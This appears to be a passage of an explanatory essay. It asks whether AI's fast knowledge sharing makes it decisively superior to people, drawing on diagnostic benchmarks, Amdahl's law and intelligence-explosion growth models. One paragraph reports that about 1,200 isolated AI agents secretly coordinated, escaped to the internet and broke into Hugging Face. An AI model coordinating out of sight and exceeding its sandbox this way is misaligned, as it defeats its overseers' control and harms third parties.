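Tests on new photographs confirmed that the retinal signal is partly real, but it is weaker in photographs from other sources. Edward Korot and colleagues (2021) built a network that recognised sex in 86.5% of photographs from the study it was trained on and 78.6% of photographs from an eye hospital. For eyes with disease at the centre of the retina, accuracy was 69.4%.

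AlphaFold's successors have a similar weakness. Matthew Masters and colleagues (2025) replaced the parts of a protein's pocket that normally hold a smaller molecule in place. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs often still predicted that the molecule would sit in the pocket. They seem to have relied partly on similar proteins in their training data rather than on the forces involved.

Accidental cues mislead people too, as the anticlockwise spirals show. But radiologists trained at different hospitals may have different habits, while copies of one network all rely on the same misleading cue.

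### Doctors against MAI-DxO

Medical diagnosis draws on a great many patterns at once, and a doctor must also decide which evidence to collect. In October 2026, *Science* published a test of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, on simulated cases of this kind. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the main results, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds how doctors did without references:

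| Cases | MAI-DxO (% correct) | Physicians (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83 | 36 with textbooks and online references, 22 without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80 | 47 |

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the system and the test. One language model plays five doctors, including one who keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one who chooses tests and one who argues against the leading diagnosis. In the test, each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI then asks questions and orders tests, and a second model, which has the full case file, reveals only what they ask for. If the file has no result for a test, the second model invents a plausible one, because a missing result would hint that the test was irrelevant.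 A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

One patient fell ill in hospital while being treated for alcohol withdrawal. An OpenAI model working without the panel suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and reached the wrong diagnosis. The panel asked whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser. The patient had, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis. The panel's total cost was $795.

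Such cases show that the system can choose useful evidence as well as interpret it. But the panel adds less than this example suggests. In the 2025 version, most of the ability came from the underlying OpenAI model, which scored 78.6% alone and 85.5% with the most accurate arrangement of panels.

But the physicians were generalists working alone. They would normally refer many of the hardest cases to specialists, whom Microsoft left out of the comparison. Reference materials alone seem to have raised the physicians' score from 22% to 36%, and colleagues might have raised it further. Doctors had also already diagnosed all 304 hard cases, because scoring required a published answer. The test therefore shows that the AI beats a lone generalist at reaching diagnoses that doctors have already made, but not that it can find something specialist teams would miss.

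The cases were also presented as text, with each scan already described by a radiologist, so neither the doctors nor the system had to spot, for example, a shadow on a lung. None of the hard cases involved a healthy patient, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that isn't there. Correct diagnoses in a simulation also don't establish that real patients would do better.

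The absence of specialists is a weaker explanation for the 33-point lead on emergency cases, because many emergency patients do see a single doctor first. It still matters which doctors took part. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported on a separate study in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* objected that the 55% figure came from only two physicians, neither of them an emergency doctor.

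Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where doctors will assess the same patients independently. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) that the emergency cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a collection of records from that same hospital. A good result there would therefore not show how well the system works at other hospitals, where Zech's networks had trouble.

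### Patterns and causes

Kepler's law gives the length of a planet's year without explaining it. Newton's law of gravity explains it and also applies to comets, moons and falling apples. Sargent calls these two levels of understanding the "Kepler stage" and the "Newton stage", terms he borrows from the economist Tjalling Koopmans.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that could predict orbits had also learned the law of gravity. They trained it on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' paths accurately, then trained it on examples of the force acting on each planet. The second task should have been easy for a network that had already learned the law. But its predicted forces were wrong, and the formula that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had learned to continue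 orbits without learning the law behind them. It was small and had learned only from orbits before the force task, so the result doesn't show what the best current models can do.

Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that people have a lasting advantage in finding causes. They say AI predicts from past data, while a person with a theory can believe something the data don't yet support and run experiments to get the missing evidence. Their example is heavier-than-air flight. By 1900 most recorded attempts had failed, and eminent scientists doubted that such flight was practical. The Wright brothers split the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to get the measurements they needed.

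This underrates what AI can do in 2026. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had no earlier proof to imitate, and MAI-DxO chooses tests that distinguish between hypotheses. Felin and Holweg are more convincing about the need for new evidence. Neither a person nor an AI could establish from photographs alone why men's retinal vessels have more branches. Hormones are one possible cause. To test this, researchers could photograph people's eyes before and after hormone treatment and compare the changes with those in similar people who had no treatment.

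## Does faster sharing by itself make AI decisively superior?

Faster sharing does not by itself make AI decisively superior. It spreads what copies of a model have learned, so its value depends on how well they learn. A decisive lead would also require faster progress at the stages of work that sharing doesn't speed up. The lead would then have to last even though rivals and ordinary users can get similar models. Kurzweil and Hinton could still be right that machines will far surpass people, but that would take more than faster sharing.

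### The case for the claim

Suppose an AI becomes as good as an experienced doctor. Its developer can load it onto a million machines that same week, whereas training one more human doctor takes about a decade. If one machine learns to recognise a new disease, it can pass this on to the rest overnight. The medical profession might be unable to keep up even if no single machine is better than a good doctor. Kurzweil had this kind of advantage in mind when he wrote that a machine at human level would necessarily soar past people. He also wrote that "a more intelligent process will inherently outcompete one that is less intelligent."

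Hinton was more cautious in his 2023 abstract. Citing backpropagation as well as sharing, he judged that big digital systems probably learn much better than brains do.

The most systematic list of such advantages is by Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. It covers faster hardware, the ability to redesign one's own mind, freedom from human biases, and four advantages in working together:

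- Copying. Raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, by the estimate Sotala cites, and most people then need further training. A copy of a digital mind costs only the hardware to run it.
- Co-operation. In a large group of people, each member is tempted to let the others do the work, because one person's effort hardly changes the result. Copies with the same goals and no interest in their own survival wouldn't have this problem.
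- Communication. Copies share the same concepts and can send far more at once.
- Skill transfer. If developers can separate a skill from the rest of a mind, one mind can master it and give it to all the others.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a similar system, with a billion copies of an AI that regularly synchronise their memories so that each knows everything any of them learned in the past hour. He defined a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any existing system across many very general fields. This is a higher bar than Hinton's comparison with one person, because existing systems include companies and the scientific community. Bostrom thought that collectives do best at problems that split into parts, which members can solve in parallel and check independently. Some problems might need a better mind, however many ordinary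 ones were available.

John Danaher, who writes about law and technology, assessed Sotala's list in a 2013 post published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He judged that the list makes a reasonably powerful case for what he called the "Decisive Advantage Thesis", the claim that future AIs will have decisive advantages over people. But he found the advantages "not quite enough in themselves", because someone still has to show that they are the kind that lead to runaway improvement or to power over people. He also wondered whether copies would co-operate perfectly, since self-interest might be useful to any intelligent machine. Sotala himself called it an open question how far AIs could realise the advantages.

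### Copying a weak model

Programmers have been able to copy software exactly for decades. By the late 1980s, millions of office computers could run identical spreadsheet programs, but machines were still far less capable than people at most things.

Copies of GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2019, could average their gradients just as copies of today's models do. They could share faster, because a 400-gigabit link would carry the whole model in 0.06 seconds, compared with 40 seconds for a model with a trillion weights. But 10,000 copies of GPT-2 could not have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The agents that solved it were far better at mathematics, and they shared what they found mainly by writing to each other.

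Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI each learn a different lesson every day. With perfect sharing, every copy gains 1,000 lessons a day instead of one. But sharing adds nothing if they all learn the same lesson, or if the lessons are too hard for any of them to learn.

Sharing is part of how models learn. By the earlier calculation, one copy working alone would need about 190 years to train on 10 trillion tokens, so today's largest models could hardly exist without sharing. But developers trained weak models in the same way, so sharing can't explain why some models are so much better than others. Better designs, more data and more computing power must be part of the explanation.

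Kurzweil made a related concession. He asked his readers to imagine 100 people from a shopping mall who have to improve human intelligence. They would not get very far, he wrote, even with a full description of how the brain works, and would probably have a hard time building a simple computer. Faster thinking and bigger memories would not immediately help. Sharing knowledge directly, which he did not consider, would be limited in much the same way. It would make all 100 people engineers if one of them already was, but otherwise it would only give them a great deal of knowledge about other things.

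Adding people to a group raises the ability of its best member only slowly. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is about 4.9 above it. So having 10,000 times as many people only roughly doubles the best person's lead. Adding copies of a single model helps even less, because the copies differ only by chance and in the material they have seen.

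Kurzweil therefore replaced the shoppers with 100 scientists and engineers, then with the equivalent of a thousand and eventually a million, all working much faster than people do. He thought such a group would bring about a rapid acceleration, but he expected machines to need time to acquire all the necessary skills and knowledge. He allowed about 15 years of "consolidation" between human-level AI and the Singularity, his name for the enormous expansion of intelligence he expected in the mid-2040s. The leading models of 2026 are already much closer to his engineers than to his shoppers, at least in mathematics and programming.

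### Speeding up one stage of research

Suppose a research team takes ten days to go from one result to the next, and spends two of those days sharing what it has learned through meetings, reports and reading. If sharing becomes instantaneous, the cycle takes eight days, so research runs 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 times as fast.

The same limit follows from Amdahl's law. If sharing takes up a fraction f of the cycle and becomes k times faster, then

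speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ k)

If sharing takes up 20% of the research cycle (f = 0.2), making it 12,000 times faster, as estimated earlier for Covenant-72B compared with speech, speeds up the whole cycle by a factor of 1.24997. Making it a hundred billion times faster, as Hinton's figures imply, gives a factor of 1.25. It makes almost no difference which estimate is right, because in both cases the other stages take up nearly all the remaining time. Eliminating sharing time would make research ten times faster only if sharing took up 90% of the cycle.

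But even a small advantage can build up. Sotala points out that a mind that works 10% faster gains more than an extra month every year. A team that works 1.25 times as fast as its rival does 12.5 years' worth of research in the time the rival does ten. If each year's worth of research doubles what a team can do, and the two started level, the faster team ends up about 5.7 (2^2.5) times as capable. That would be a large lead, provided the rival couldn't copy the results.

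Faster sharing can also change what a group attempts. Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. Sotala cites the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems, in which a larger fraction of the work can run in parallel. Similarly, a team that can share knowledge easily might pursue a thousand lines of research instead of ten.

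The most important reply is that AI can speed up the other stages too. Hinton gave an example from his own work in an October interview, recounted by the Chinese site Huxiu in *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026). He said he had gone back to an algorithm he studied 30 years ago and discussed a new idea about it with GPT. The model found a problem in the idea, suggested an experiment and ran it on a small dataset, then on a larger one. The results came back in minutes. In the past, he would have asked a graduate student to write the code and waited a week.

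The ten-day cycle shows how much such changes could add. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them:

| Stage | Now (days) | Instant sharing | Ideas and coding also 10 times faster | Experiments also 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing results | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ideas and coding | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Experiments | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Checking | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
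| Whole cycle | 10 | 8 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Speed-up | 1 | 1.25 | 2.3 | 5.9 |

Most of the final speed-up comes from faster thinking and faster experiments. Both may well be possible, but someone who relies on them is no longer arguing that sharing alone is enough. In the last column, checking takes up more than half of the remaining time.

### A workforce of copies

Hinton has since co-authored a paper whose argument relies on these other premises. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) considers whether AI that does AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. The 22 authors also include fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

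The argument has two steps. AI systems that can do research enlarge the research workforce, and this workforce then builds better systems, which enlarge it further. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. Dividing one figure by the other gives

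10,000,000,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 20 million researchers

The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, so the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that the leading companies employ. It assumes that models as good as expert researchers would cost about as much to run as today's models do. Reaching these numbers would take all of the company's capacity for running models, including what now serves customers.

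This argument depends on copying, since the company has to train only one expert model to get millions of workers. Weight sharing isn't part of it. The paper therefore shows that the case for explosive progress doesn't depend on Hinton's trillions of bits a second, although one paper with 22 authors can't show that he has changed his mind about sharing. Kurzweil's simpler point, that one machine can learn a skill for all the others, is enough to explain how the data centre gets its workers.

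The next step is to work out whether progress would speed up or fade. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues use a standard model from economics:

increase in A per month = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, and λ measures how much more a larger workforce achieves. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and the percentage growth of A each month is then proportional to

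A^(λ − β)

Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Averaging the central estimates from three fields of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

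Faster sharing would affect growth in this model through λ. Researchers who don't know what others have found will repeat it, so doubling their number less than doubles what they discover. If that duplication keeps λ down to 0.9, growth slows by about 7% with every doubling of A. If better sharing raised λ to 1.1, growth would speed up by about 6% with every doubling. Better sharing could therefore turn slowing progress into accelerating progress, but only if other factors had already brought the two forces close to balance.

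Nobody has measured λ for AI researchers. The estimates use the number of people who published papers in each field, and they are very uncertain. Progress accelerates only if λ ÷ β exceeds 1, and in two of the three fields the 90% range for this ratio includes values well below 1. The average for λ implies that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with Brooks's law and with the duplicated work of AI agents.

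Chan and colleagues describe, with alarm, one case in which agents pooled their efforts. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on cybersecurity tests set up a makeshift message board. They gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This supports Sotala's expectation that copies will co-operate readily. The agents co-operated by exchanging text, and the break-in depended on their hacking skill as well as their ability to communicate.

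### Computing power and experiments

A company with 20 million AI researchers would still have a limited number of chips on which to test their ideas. If it had a million chips for experiments, each researcher would get one chip for 72 minutes a day. Sharing every result instantly would reduce the time wasted on repeated experiments, but it wouldn't give the researchers more chip time.

This limit is more serious if experiments have to be large. If researchers can test an idea on a small model and predict how it will work in a large one, 72 minutes may be useful. But Chan and colleagues cite an analysis which finds that, if tests have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the available evidence suggests better software alone can't produce an explosion. More efficient software would let developers train larger models, which would then need larger tests. Chan and colleagues consider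 the question open, noting that researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models and might learn to do it better.

The world's stock of AI computing power has also doubled every seven months since 2022, or more than tripled each year, according to Epoch AI data reported in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. But to sustain this growth, companies have to build factories, data centres and power supplies, which takes years, and people still do most of the physical work.

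Some stages also take a fixed time. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and copies in training already share their gradients at every step, so there is little left to gain from sharing faster. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time needed to complete one cycle of improvement the generation time. He shows that growth can't head towards infinity at a definite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Ord also notes that growth could still be faster than exponential without this, so a long training run doesn't rule out a very large lead. Developers can shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much this will help.

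Outside computing, the delays are longer. Chan and colleagues give the example of a vaccine, which AI might design in a day but which someone would still have to manufacture, distribute and give to each person. Faster sharing also doesn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for a year. Simulations could replace some experiments, as AlphaFold has done for many protein structures, but AlphaFold was trained on the results of decades of real experiments.

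### McDermott's objections

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale and an early critic of Kurzweil, questioned parts of the argument that come before knowledge sharing. He replied to the book in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (McDermott, 2006), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. According to Proulx's (2007) summary, he objected that Kurzweil had offered no proof that the Singularity was near, that scanning a brain into a computer would not make anyone understand intelligence, and that it was unrealistic to expect machines to increase their abilities without limit.

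The AI researcher Ben Goertzel answered in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). He agreed that Kurzweil was too confident and wanted the predictions to include margins of error. He thought the Singularity was a serious hypothesis, but preferred to prepare for several possible futures, including steady progress, dead ends and various kinds of Singularity. He also suggested a route to human-level AI that doesn't require brain scanning. Developers could put talking parrots into a virtual world such as Second Life, where each would have its own knowledge and habits and learn language from thousands of human players.

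Neither man's picture matches what happened. Developers got furthest by training networks on text, so McDermott's objection about brain scans has lost most of its force. His objection about limits is correct, and Chan and colleagues agree that self-improvement must eventually slow down as it approaches physical limits. But those limits would keep people from being left behind only if they were close to human ability, and Sotala sees no good reason to assume that brains are anywhere near the physical limits of computation.

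### Leads that leak

Even a large lead is not decisive if others can catch up. In the 2008 debate, Hanson expected advantages to spread from one AI project to others. Rivals buy a new technology, copy it, hire the people who built it, or work it out themselves once they know it is possible. Britain industrialised first, but other countries soon adopted its machines and methods, and some overtook it.

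The ease of copying that Kurzweil and Hinton emphasise makes leaks worse. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies the file gets everything that training put into it, whereas nobody can steal a human research team's skills that quickly. Rivals can also train their own models on its answers, and companies sometimes publish their models' weights.

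A short delay could matter much more if progress accelerated, though. If progress were ten times as fast, the three-month lag of the best open-weight models would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A follower who downloads the weights also needs enough hardware to run millions of copies. If a company keeps its best model secret, outsiders may not know how far behind they are. Chan and colleagues warn that people with secret or privileged access to such systems could threaten existing institutions. In that case, one company or government might have a decisive advantage over everyone else, including those with their own AI.

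In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton AI researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasise a different delay. They argue that AI will take decades to change the economy because people and organisations adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from simply replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. Similarly, even if a million copies of a medical AI were ready tomorrow, hospitals might still have to change their records, rules and responsibilities before using them.

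This argument is weakest for AI research, where the developer is also the user. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI systems completed 1% of the company's research and development with only general human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. Slow adoption also doesn't prove that people can compete. A hospital that rejects a better system keeps employing doctors, but its patients get worse diagnoses. Adoption affects superiority mainly when an AI has to learn from real use, because a system that hospitals keep out can't learn how those hospitals work.

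### When would people stop adding anything?

The definition of "decisively superior" compares AI with people who have their institutions and tools, which include AI. A doctor with access to the best diagnostic model can use what the model's copies have learned without having to absorb it at 10 bits a second. As long as the doctor and the model together do better than the model alone, people still contribute something. For instance, the combined forecasts of stock analysts and an AI were better than the AI's own.

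A human contribution can disappear even if the person gets no worse. Suppose that a doctor reviews 1,000 of an AI's diagnoses, corrects half of its mistakes and wrongly overrules 1% of its correct answers:

| AI's mistakes before review | Mistakes the doctor corrects | Correct answers the doctor overrules | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 9 | 59 |
| 20 | 10 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 9.95 | 12.45 |

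The review is very useful when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, nearly useless at 2%, and harmful at 0.5%. If c is the fraction of mistakes the reviewer corrects and f the fraction of correct answers the reviewer overrules, the review helps only while

AI's error rate > f ÷ (c + f)

A reviewer can stay useful for longer by overruling the AI only with strong evidence. Reviews also take time. If an AI finishes a piece of work in ten minutes and a person needs an hour to check it, the check makes the whole process take seven times as long, and a competitor may skip it. Chan and colleagues add that people who take less part in AI research may lose the expertise they need to find its mistakes. That would lower c in the formula and raise the threshold.

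In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament that allowed any kind of help, against a field that included grandmasters with their own computers. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust and which positions to examine further. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely improves their moves.

In research, people may remain useful for longer, because someone has to decide what is worth finding out and whether a result matters. Hinton chose the algorithm that GPT tested for him in minutes, and he recognised why it was worth another look. Models in 2026 are still poor at judging research proposals. That could change, but it would take better judgement, not faster sharing. People might also keep up by changing themselves. Kurzweil expects them to merge with their machines, and Chan and colleagues raise the speculative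 possibility that AI could help develop brain implants that let people think and coordinate much faster.
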